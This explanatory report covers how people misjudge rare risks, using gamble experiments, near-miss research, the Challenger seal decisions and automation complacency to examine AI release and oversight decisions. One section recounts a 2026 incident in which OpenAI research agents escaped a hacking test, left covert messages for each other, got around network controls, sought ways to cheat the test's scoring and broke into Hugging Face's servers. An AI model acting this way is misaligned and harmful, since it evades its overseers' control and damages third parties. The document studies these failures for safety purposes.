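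People in these experiments usually looked at even less evidence. Wulff and colleagues found that the median person sampled 20 outcomes before choosing, and that 36% of the time the person never saw at least one of the possible outcomes. People mostly responded sensibly to what they had seen. When they had missed an outcome, they chose the option that had the better average in their sample 89% of the time.

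Small samples do not seem to be the whole explanation, however. Wulff and colleagues also looked at 3,681 choices in which people had seen outcomes at close to their true rates. These people still chose differently from those who had read the odds. Six gambles had enough data to examine separately, and five of them showed this difference.

In *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020) tried to separate the gap's possible causes. They had 198 people value gambles based on decks of colored cards, in which one color paid more than the other. Some participants read the percentage of each color. Others saw every card in a 40-card deck, with or without an on-screen record of the cards, and some of those with a record did not know they had seen the whole deck. A final group saw only 18 cards, in which the colors could not appear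 in their true proportions.

The overall gap was 9.35 percentage points, close to the average in earlier research. In the simplest comparison of people's choices, seeing the rare color less often than its true probability was the only single cause with a statistically significant effect. When people had seen the whole deck, they generally overweighted rare events, as prospect theory predicts. The median weight for a 5% chance of winning £16 was 12% among people who read the odds, 10% among those who saw the full deck with a record, and 4% among those who had seen too few of the rare cards.

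Memory, or people's doubts about their memory, may also have contributed. When the chance of winning was 2.5%, people who saw the whole deck but had no record of it gave that chance a median weight of 1.9%, compared with 9.6% for those who read the odds. This difference was significant, even though the two groups had the same information. None of the gambles involved losing money, so the results may not apply to disasters.

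If people give rare failures too little weight because their samples are small, a release committee should focus more on how little it has seen. But a larger sample will not be enough if people also give too little weight to failures that appear in it at their true rate.

### When people have both the odds and experience

AI developers usually have both risk reports and experience of their systems. Yechiam, Rakow and Newell (2015), in *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries*, tested how people choose when they have both kinds of information. Their 89 participants made 200 choices on a grid of buttons divided into a safe area and a risky one. Pressing a safe button usually lost 2 pence, with a 1-in-200 chance of losing 8. Pressing a risky button usually lost 1 penny, with a 1-in-200 chance of losing 200. The average loss was about 2 pence in both areas, and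 the odds stayed on the screen throughout.

Some people saw only the results of their own choices. Others also saw, every second turn, a summary of what all 130 buttons in each area had just produced. Each summary had about a 48% chance (1 − 0.995^130) of including at least one 200-pence loss, so these people were often reminded of the danger. They still chose the risky area 34% more often than those without summaries. Seeing just one random result from each area had a similar effect.

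Yechiam and colleagues suggest that people paid less attention to how much the risky area could lose than to how often it did better. In a typical summary, at least 129 of the risky area's 130 buttons lost less than the safe ones. People took slightly less risk after a summary that included a large loss, though this change was only marginally significant. Two large losses had no more effect than one. When the risky area had frequent small losses instead of rare large ones, the summaries made no clear difference.

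Two further experiments gave weaker results, with an overall effect that was only marginally significant in each. In one, the large loss was 300, which made the risky area worse on average, but people with summaries still chose it 16% more often. The evidence that summaries increase risk-taking is therefore modest, but none of the three experiments showed any sign that accurate summaries made people more careful.

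### A risk report followed by months of safe use

No study has followed an AI team over time, but these experiments suggest how its attitude to rare failures might change. For example, a team might read a report before launch that puts the chance of a serious failure at 1% a month, and worry as if it were 4%. After six months without a serious failure, when its memory of the report has faded, the team may act as if the chance were well below 1%, although the system has not changed.

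Six months without a failure are very weak evidence that the report was wrong. The chance of such a run is 94% if the monthly risk is 1%, and 99% if it is 0.1%. Someone who initially thought these two risks equally likely should still give the higher one a probability of about 49%. A team that relaxes much more than this might be too cautious about the original launch and too willing to approve later updates, when the system may have more users and more power to act.

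Repeating the information might not solve the problem. A weekly dashboard that usually shows no serious incidents resembles the summaries in Yechiam and colleagues' experiments, and could make the team bolder even if it also shows the original estimate. A single running record in which every past failure stays visible might work better, since people in the Nottingham study gave rare cards more weight when they had such a record. Timing may also matter, since Yechiam and colleagues cite earlier research in which a description of the risks had more effect on people with little experience to rely on.

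The comparison with laboratory gambles has limits. A company with millions of users sees far more outcomes than a student who presses a button 20 times, so it would quickly notice a fault that affected 1% of conversations. The inference applies to failures so rare, or dependent on such unusual conditions, that no one at the company has ever seen one. It also leaves out near misses, which could change how safe the period seemed.

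Differences in experience might also help explain why developers and outside critics disagree about risk. Hertwig and Wulff compare a parent who has only read about a vaccine's side effects with a doctor who relies on having given it to many patients. If the vaccine causes a seizure in 2 of every 10,000 children, the doctor would have to give 23,024 injections to have a 99% chance of seeing one. The parent may overweight the risk, while the doctor may hardly think about it. A critic who has read about AI disasters and an engineer who uses the system every day could be in similar positions, and how worried either of them is would not reliably indicate the risk.

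Hertwig and Wulff also point out that the parent's error would matter less if the same document gave the risk of leaving a child unvaccinated, because the parent would then overweight both dangers. An AI risk report could likewise describe the unlikely harms of delay next to the unlikely harms of release.

### The black swan hypothesis

*A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park et al., 2024) builds a mathematical theory of disasters on people's misjudgment of rare losses. Lee and colleagues argue that what Taleb called black swans can happen even in a world that never changes, if people misjudge both how likely an event is and how bad it would be. Engineers who try to prevent black swans usually assume that changes in the world cause them.

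One example from Lee and colleagues is the death of Victor Prather, who tested a space suit in a high-altitude balloon in 1961. The test succeeded, but after landing at sea he opened his faceplate for fresh air. He then slipped into the water while attaching himself to a rescue line, and his suit flooded. The planners had underestimated the danger of what seemed a very minor detail. A less convincing example is the bankruptcy of the bank Lehman Brothers in 2008. They say it came without any precursor when investors' perceptions changed within 72 hours, but the bank's shares had been falling for months.

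Their model is a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of choices. At each step, a person is in some state and takes an action. The action brings a reward or a loss and leads to a new state with a certain probability. Lee and colleagues use three versions of this process:

- The true process has the real rewards and probabilities.
- The perceived process has the same states and actions, but one function distorts the rewards and another distorts the probabilities.
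- The estimated process is what the person works out from limited experience of the perceived one.

In this model, a black swan is a combination of a state and an action that has a tiny but nonzero probability, which the person perceives as zero. The true loss must also exceed the perceived loss by more than some large threshold. Suppose the threshold is 500, and giving an AI system access to a company's servers has a 0.01% chance of causing a loss of 999. If the company thinks this failure could never happen and would cause a loss of only 100, the failure is a black swan.

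Lee and colleagues prove several theorems about when distorted perceptions lead to bad choices. Theorem 1 covers a single choice in which each action has a fixed reward. The person still chooses the best action, because the distortion changes how large the rewards seem but not their order. Theorem 2 extends this to any number of steps when there are only two possible states. Its proof assumes that rewards come only at the end, and relies on the distortion never making the less likely state seem the more likely one.

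Theorem 3 shows that a plan can go wrong once there are three states and two steps, even if the person judges every reward correctly. For example, suppose a company can pay 8 for a safety test that would prevent a 1% chance of losing 1,000. The test is worth buying because the expected loss without it is 10. But a company that treats the 1% chance as 0.5% calculates an expected loss of only 5 and skips the test. Lee and colleagues conclude that errors grow as situations become more complex and plans become longer, but the theorem proves only that such errors occur in some cases.

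According to Theorem 4, the values from the estimated process approach those of the perceived process as the person gains experience. Under certain conditions, however, the perceived values still differ from the true ones, no matter how long the person learns. The minimum gap grows with the distortion of losses, the range of losses that people badly misjudge, and the lowest probability of a black swan. The formula guarantees a gap only if the badly misjudged losses make up more than half of the range of possible losses, which is a demanding condition.

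Theorem 5 is about how long it takes to encounter a black swan. The more likely such events are, the sooner one will occur, so people need to correct their perceptions more often. This conclusion is sensible, but the published formula appears to contain an error. If an event has a 0.1% chance of occurring at each step, the formula gives a negative number of steps to reach a 50% chance of encountering it. The usual calculation, log(0.5)/log(0.999), gives about 693 steps.

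Lee and colleagues present their distortion functions as a formal version of prospect theory, but they assume that people overweight rare gains and underweight rare losses. Tversky and Kahneman found that people overweight both. Lee and colleagues' own insurance example also conflicts with their assumption. They say that most people would pay 15 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000, which is an expected loss of 10. A weight of 4% would explain this choice, because the expected loss would then seem to be 40. With a weight below 1%, it would seem to be less than 10, which would make the insurance even less attractive.

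Lee and colleagues' assumption better fits the research on learning from experience. Someone who has seen 50 safe trials may well treat a failure with a 1% chance as impossible. But they prove results about a model, and don't report testing whether AI developers, or anyone else, perceive losses the way the model assumes.

Theorem 4 also depends on what causes the underweighting. In the model, the distortion is fixed, so more data cannot correct it. If people underweight rare losses mainly because they have seen too few outcomes, as Cubitt and colleagues' results suggest, a large enough sample should correct most of the error. But in Yechiam and colleagues' results, people who saw many more outcomes took more risk. For a disaster that has never happened, a company could not rely on gathering more data, because it would have to run the risk many times to get a large enough sample.

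## Do near misses warn organizations or reassure them?

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not, partly because of luck. Near misses are much more common than accidents and often have the same causes, so they ought to be a good source of warnings about disasters a company has never had. But a near miss also looks like a success, because nothing bad happened. Most of the evidence on how people interpret near misses comes from experiments with students, members of the public and NASA staff. The best-documented case at an AI company is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company after several weeks of warnings.

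### Managers who got lucky

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, had students and NASA employees and contractors rate the manager of a fictional unmanned spacecraft project. The manager, short of time before the launch, skipped a peer review and did not investigate a possible design flaw. Each participant read one of three endings. In the first, the mission went well. In the second, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft could still send its data because the sun happened to be in a favorable position. In the third, the sun was in a less favorable position and the mission failed.

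People rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, but significantly differently after the failure. This is partly outcome bias, since he made the same decisions each time. But the near miss also showed, as the success did not, that the flaw was real and that he should have looked into it. On that evidence, people should have rated him lower after the near miss than after the success. NASA staff made the same mistake as students, so working on space missions did not seem to protect them from it.

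In a second set of studies, students operated a simulated Mars rover and decided each day whether to risk damaging its wheels. In one experiment, everyone saw data on how often wheels failed, and one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often.

Dillon and Tinsley found that people felt safer after a near miss without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure, so underestimating that probability may not explain their response. They speculate that the feeling comes from association and the estimate from applying rules, which would allow one to change without the other.

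If near misses also make release committees more willing to accept the same risk, asking members for forecasts won't reveal it. A committee might put the chance of a serious failure at 5% both before and after a near miss, and be well calibrated each time, yet accept that risk more readily the second time. To notice the change, a company would have to check the committee's forecasts and also compare the risks it has accepted over the years.

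### Disasters avoided and disasters that almost happened

Near misses can make people more or less cautious, depending on how people interpret them. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, asked people to make decisions about evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and operating a deep-water oil rig with a storm approaching. Participants' real experience with such hazards varied. Those who interpreted an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and were less likely to take precautions, while those who recognized it as a disaster that almost happened were more likely to take them.

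In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses. Many events could be interpreted as either. If a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, residents may conclude that the city can cope with hurricanes or that they were lucky. Dillon thinks the interpretation mainly changes how bad people feel the consequences would be, and has less effect on how likely they think a disaster is. That fits the earlier finding about people who felt safer without changing their estimates.

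*Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) reports a later hurricane experiment that included people who had heard nothing about earlier storms. People who read about a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than this group, and less likely than people who read about a near miss with obvious bad effects. The harmless near miss made people more optimistic in general, which helped explain their choices, but it did not change their general willingness to take risks.

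Most of these storms were imaginary, and the evidence from real ones is more mixed. Dillon describes a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of South Carolina residents, many of whom had evacuated in 1996 for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran threatened South Carolina later that year, the unnecessary evacuation had little effect on whether people left. But evacuating unnecessarily is a different experience from staying home unharmed.

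Studies suggest that organizations can learn from near misses when the danger is obvious. Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they became safer after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was plain, but not after near misses with no clear sign of serious danger. Leaders may be able to help organizations recognize near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of anomalies on NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010, which found that NASA was more likely to recognize near misses when its leaders emphasized safety and the importance of the projects. That is only a correlation, and leaders may talk more about safety when engineers are already worried.

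Tinsley has since written that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses. This is a good reason to investigate near misses, but it doesn't show that most near misses lead to disasters, because it leaves out near misses that weren't followed by a disaster.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

*The Challenger Launch Decision*, a 1996 book by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, is the best-known account of an organization that grew used to warnings. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had designed the joints so that hot gas would never damage the two rubber seals, called O-rings, in each one.

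On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, gas eroded one of the O-rings. Engineers investigated, found an explanation, and calculated how much erosion a ring could survive. The damage was well within that limit, and the joint had a second ring as a backup, so they judged the risk acceptable. When similar damage appeared on later flights, they could compare it with damage they had already accepted. The shuttle kept flying even after soot showed in 1985 that gas had got past a first ring on one flight, and after a first ring failed completely on another and gas began to erode its backup.

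Vaughan found the same sequence repeated over these years. A sign of danger appeared, and engineers officially acknowledged that the risk was higher than they had thought. They reviewed the evidence and officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Its safe return became evidence for the next review. Engineers at first expected no damage to the joint, then accepted a little, and later accepted that the joint could rely on its backup. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, meaning that people gradually accept a warning sign as normal because nothing bad has followed.

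The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, criticized the reasoning in these reviews. On one flight, the erosion had reached a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant that the design had a flaw nobody fully understood. The next flight might do three times as much damage for reasons the tests had not covered.

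Before the accident, NASA's engineers had reported the damage and analyzed it, and managers had followed the rules for accepting risks. Vaughan came to reject the widespread view that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule, though she had begun with a similar suspicion. She thought pressure to launch mattered mainly by shaping what people at NASA regarded as normal. If she is right, neither a simple story about incentives nor one about errors of judgment fits the accident, because each decision looked reasonable to people who had accepted the previous one.

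Her account is harder to apply to the night before the launch, when engineers did object. According to Vice's *How Mistakes Were Made*, Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, described the risk of low temperatures in a conference call and urged NASA to wait. Larry Mulloy, a NASA manager, replied, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch — next April?" Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

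The engineers had a weak case on paper, partly because they had concentrated on flights with damaged seals. Some of those flights were in warm weather, so the cold did not seem to matter much. The pattern became clear only when the commission later compared these near misses with the flights that had no damage. Every launch below 61°F had some seal damage, compared with only 4 of the 21 warmer ones.

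### Normalization of deviance in AI agents

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents in a blog post, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Developers know that language models sometimes ignore instructions, and that an attacker can hide new instructions in a web page or email that an agent reads. Yet companies increasingly let agents act on what they read without asking a person first. Rehberger argued that because this usually goes well, companies become less careful and come to treat the absence of a successful attack as proof that their systems are secure. He cited AI products that companies released even though their own documentation warned customers about such attacks.

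The comparison is reasonable, but Rehberger supported it with examples and did not measure whether companies had become less careful over time. A company that releases a product with a known weakness may have decided from the start that the benefits outweighed the risk. Showing that deviance had become normal would require evidence that the company's standard had changed, as NASA's did. For example, a company might require human approval for every command an agent runs, then only for commands that delete files, and then for none, justifying each change by the lack of trouble after the previous one.

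This cycle could also move much faster with agents than with the shuttle, which flew 24 times in nearly five years before *Challenger*'s last launch. A company can run thousands of agents in a day. If each run without visible harm makes staff a little more comfortable, their standards could slip within weeks.

### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

In spring and summer 2026, OpenAI was training and testing models that work as agents. One test, ExploitGym, measured how well they could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to see what the models could do, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. Most of the trouble came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The important human decisions were therefore about internal use and when to stop it.

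According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, staff first noticed a warning sign around May 26. By then, agents that were supposed to work separately had begun leaving messages for each other on a shared internal service, and some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw an agent using the service this way and also saw instances of the unauthorized internet access. OpenAI's timeline lists no response at that point.

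On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents had gained administrator access to the shared service the day before, and they kept it for more than a week.

Late on July 4, the agents' heavy activity made the service unavailable. When staff investigated on July 5, they found the deeper compromise. They took the service offline the same day and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of July 6, they had rebuilt the service with new restrictions and told the software's developer about the flaw. Tests of hacking ability resumed on July 7.

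The next day, agents reached the internet again and set up another message board. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it, and OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After a new alert on July 19, OpenAI's staff found evidence that its agents had been involved. They stopped the tests, and OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20.

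The early warnings took some time to become public. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) covered a talk by OpenAI executives in early August and dated the discovery of the messages to early July. Three weeks later, OpenAI reported that a team had seen them in May. OpenAI accepted that, in hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and Metz and Stone led *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* with this admission. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, wrote more bluntly that OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs.

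Some of the staff who investigated on June 27 knew about the message board. Yet OpenAI reports that during the repairs of early July, the board's existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders" in charge of detecting and responding to incidents. Vaughan described a similar problem at NASA, where information got lost between departments or lost its urgency as it moved up the hierarchy. If OpenAI's leaders had known about the events of May and June, they might have treated the July 5 incident as the latest in a series of escapes instead of a single, fixable security problem.

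### What outsiders found

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to study the agents, and they spent a total of six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seemed mainly interested in how the test scored them, so that they could find a way to cheat. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible.

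The investigators mainly set out to explain the agents' behavior. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies, so they did not judge whether staff should have acted sooner. METR acknowledges that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing choices, though it stands by its conclusions. The public account of the human decisions therefore comes mostly from OpenAI, which had a legal interest in how it described them. Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company two days before it published the report.

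Months before the break-in, two employees emailed top executives with concerns that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to a New York Times report of September 29, 2026, republished by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The employees said that executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, and that the company added no new security measures.

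Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, told The New York Times that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them. He said it continued to improve its security practices, recognized "a need to move faster", and had slowed some AI development. His quoted reply did not address the emails specifically. The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, as its article notes, but its reporters had seen the emails.

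The emails are evidence of incentives as well as errors. If the employees' account is accurate, executives heard a specific concern and gave the schedule as their reason for going ahead. The concern turned out to be justified. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. However, a large company gets many warnings from its employees, and the newspaper had reason to look for the ones that came true.

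### What harmless escapes reveal

Suppose that each time agents escape from a test, the escape has a 10% chance of ending in disaster. The chance that three escapes in a row all avoid disaster is 0.9³, or 73%. The table shows how little a company could learn from this result about the danger of each escape.

| Chance that an escape ends in disaster | Chance that three in a row are harmless |
|---|---|
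| 1% | 97% |
| 10% | 73% |
| 30% | 34% |
| 50% | 12.5% |

After three near misses in a row, the company could rule out only very high chances of disaster. Three harmless outcomes in a row would be less than 5% likely only if each incident had more than a 63% chance of ending in disaster.

The same three escapes can reveal a lot about how often escapes happen. Suppose that a company's containment is either good, with an average of one escape every ten quarters, or poor, with an average of three a quarter. If escapes happen independently and the average number per quarter is λ, the chance of exactly three in a quarter is

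P(3) = λ³ × e^(−λ) / 6

The chance of three escapes is about 0.015% if containment is good (λ = 0.1) and 22% if it is poor (λ = 3), almost 1,500 times as high. A committee that began 99% sure that its containment was good should now be about 94% sure that it is poor. If each escape has a 10% chance of ending in disaster, its estimate of the chance of disaster in the next quarter should rise from about 1% to about 24%. A committee that treated the three escapes as successes would instead become more relaxed.

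OpenAI's warnings fit this calculation only loosely. Of the three dates, May 26, June 27 and July 5, the last two belong to the same compromise, so they shouldn't count as independent escapes. If the repairs had reduced the average from three escapes a quarter to one, the chance of a disaster would have fallen to about 10% a quarter, which is still high. The 10% chance of disaster per escape is invented, and the real figure probably rises as models become more capable, which would make earlier harmless escapes even less reassuring.

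A near miss is better news if a safeguard, rather than luck, prevented the disaster, but it can be hard to tell which did. On July 9, OpenAI's network controls stopped an agent that was trying to reach the internet. Anyone reviewing the test then could have counted this as a success for the controls, but the agent later found a way around them.

The way a company describes a near miss may also affect how people respond to it. OpenAI's report supports both of the interpretations that Tinsley and colleagues studied. OpenAI says that the incident did not affect its customer data or products, calls it an "outlier scenario", and says that the safeguards on its public products would have caught the dangerous behavior. These statements may all be true, but they encourage readers to think of a disaster that OpenAI's normal safeguards would have prevented. The report encourages the other interpretation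 when it describes the break-in as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization and predicts more sophisticated attacks.

OpenAI publicly described the incident as a "warning shot" (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*). In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The break-in was an actual failure for Hugging Face, but a near miss compared with what similar agents could do to a hospital or a power grid. OpenAI later withheld models over safety concerns, so the incident does not seem to have reassured its leaders, at least for a time.

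### How the warnings looked at the time

The alerts of May and June stand out in hindsight. Vaughan argued that NASA's engineers had received mixed, weak or routine signals, which looked like a clear series only after the accident. Staff at OpenAI may have been in the same position. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things, so staff might well have taken an alert about an attack during ExploitGym as a sign that the test was working.

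Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar alerts its staff received that summer, or how many were false alarms. If there were hundreds, stopping a test each time would have made the tests nearly useless. Suppose that 1% of alerts reveal a real escape, that 10% of escapes end in disaster, and that a disaster causes a loss of 999 units. The expected loss from ignoring an alert is then about 1 unit (0.01 × 0.1 × 999), so stopping the test is worthwhile only if the loss from stopping is smaller than that.

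This defense applies better to an uninvestigated alert than to the decision of June 27. By the time the on-call staff gave their advice, they knew that agents were passing messages and moving through the network. In the same example, the expected loss from continuing is about 100 once an escape is confirmed. The staff may have thought the agents were still safely contained, or they may have had no clear authority to stop a test that other people wanted to finish. OpenAI has not published the staff's reasoning, so we cannot tell whether earlier harmless escapes had made them complacent.

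The response of July 5 is evidence that OpenAI did not simply ignore warnings. Staff shut down the service within hours of opening the investigation and kept it offline until they had closed the holes they found. They also gave the software's developer a chance to protect other customers. They would have had little reason to do any of this if they had regarded the agents' behavior as normal.

But the repairs addressed only how the agents had escaped, so the agents still had the same reasons to try. OpenAI later found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The research model had also learned during training to look for forbidden shortcuts when the intended tools did not work. OpenAI's decision to restart the tests after two days resembled the reviews at NASA, where engineers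 found a plausible explanation for each problem and flights resumed. But OpenAI's staff seem to have believed that the problem was gone, whereas NASA's engineers knew that the seals would probably erode again and had decided that this was acceptable. A few decisions in six weeks, perhaps by different people, are not enough to show that deviance had become normal at OpenAI.

On June 27, staff seem to have needed a reason to stop the test, much as Thiokol's engineers had to prove that a cold launch was dangerous. OpenAI has since reversed this default for the most severe alerts, and now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

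The rule could become less effective if most of the severe alerts turn out to be false. According to AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, most people see even real near misses as false alarms until something bad happens, and safety professionals are nearly alone in routinely treating them as warnings. Staff who have cleared 50 harmless alerts may look less closely at the next one. The South Carolina hurricane study gives some hope that they would not, but those residents had been through only one unnecessary evacuation, while a security team might have several false alarms a week. OpenAI could check whether staff are becoming less careful by recording how long they spend on each alert, how often they pause a test, and how many dismissed alerts later prove real.

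## Do human overseers catch rare AI errors?

Companies often justify giving an AI system more power by promising that a person will check what it does. For example, a programmer approves a coding agent's commands before they run, a doctor makes the final decision after using a diagnostic tool, and a safety driver can brake a self-driving test car. A release committee that relies on such a person has to guess how many of the system's serious errors that person will catch. If the guess is too high, the committee will underestimate the risk, even if it knows exactly how often the system makes errors.

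Suppose an AI agent takes 10 million actions a year and makes a serious error in one of every 10,000, or 1,000 errors in all. Overseers miss 10 of these errors if they catch 99%, and 300 if they catch 70%. Suppose also that each missed error causes a loss of 1 and that the agent is otherwise worth 100. A committee that believes the catch rate is 99% expects a net gain of 90 from the release, but if the rate is actually 70%, the expected value is −200. The release breaks even at a catch rate of 90%.

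The work would also be very dull. An overseer who spent five seconds on each action would go nearly 14 hours, on average, between serious errors. Most of the evidence on how people cope with such work comes from radiologists, drivers, soldiers, students and programmers, and very little comes from AI companies' staff watching their own systems.

### Complacency and bias

Automation complacency is watching a machine less closely because it usually works. A driver whose car has steered well for an hour may stop looking at the road. Automation bias is following a machine's advice even when other available evidence contradicts it, as when a doctor correctly reads a scan as normal and then changes her mind because the software disagrees.

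Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap, because both depend on where people direct their attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with watching the machine. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevent it.

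In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers performed two flying tasks on a simulator while an automatic system monitored the engines. When the system's reliability stayed constant, the volunteers noticed only about a third of its failures. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they noticed about 82%. Developers aim for steady reliability, so they may be creating the conditions in which people are least likely to notice failures.

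The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than a person, and then ask a person to make sure it is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" because if a computer weighs more factors than people can, and does so faster, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The overseer can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

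She also noticed that overseers lose the skills they need in an emergency, because the machine does the routine work that used to keep them in practice. Making them record the machine's readings does not ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in, and clicking "approve" takes even less attention.

### Why people miss rare errors

People miss more rare events the longer they watch for them. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped two steps instead of one. They missed roughly 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and about a quarter after that. Citing his work, Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. The overseer in the example would need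 to stay alert for 14 hours to see one error.

People also miss rare things when they have no time limit. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one. They missed 30% when only 1% of the displays contained one, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

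Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the women whose scans they read in that period had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in one laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed. The radiologists knew the second session was a study, which might have made them more careful, but they presumably tried at least as hard when they believed a patient's life was at stake.

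The effect may be much larger for the rarest targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched luggage for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A serious AI error that occurs once in 10,000 actions, or 0.01% of the time, is well below that lower threshold.

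People miss rare targets partly because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that rarity mainly makes people more willing to answer "absent", and affects their ability to tell a target from something harmless less. Demanding more evidence can be reasonable. Suppose a command has an odd feature that is 20 times as common among dangerous commands as among safe ones. If half of all commands are dangerous, this one has a 95% chance of being dangerous. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, the chance is about 0.2%, and a reviewer who approves the command will be right about 499 times in 500.

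But it would still be worth stopping the command if running a dangerous one did more than about 500 times as much harm as stopping a safe one. A reviewer who considers only how often errors happen will approve the command anyway.

Feedback may make overseers more reluctant to report rare errors. In several experiments that Caruso and colleagues discuss, people were more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but only if they were told after each answer whether it was correct. Someone who approves an AI agent's commands gets a crude version of this feedback every time nothing breaks.

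Some misses are just slips of the hand. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people who get used to answering "absent" often press the key too quickly, and that many of these misses disappear if they can correct their last answer. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* reports that later studies found corrections help only marginally when the search is hard. An undo button would therefore help programmers who notice a mistake right after making it, but not those who never understood what the command did.

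### A test car in Arizona and missile crews in Iraq

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software never recognized her as a pedestrian and kept changing its classification of her, so it failed to predict her path. The operator behind the wheel was supposed to take over in such cases, but she was looking down at her phone for most of those seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

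The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and inadequate measures against their complacency. Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one some months before the crash. A camera filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

Uber had been relying on the operator for months before her lapse, which lasted seconds. The company had put a car on public roads at night that could not handle a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and its main protection was one person watching the road for hours while the car drove itself. A more conscientious operator might have saved Herzberg, but across many operators and many nights, it was predictable that one of them would look away at the wrong moment.

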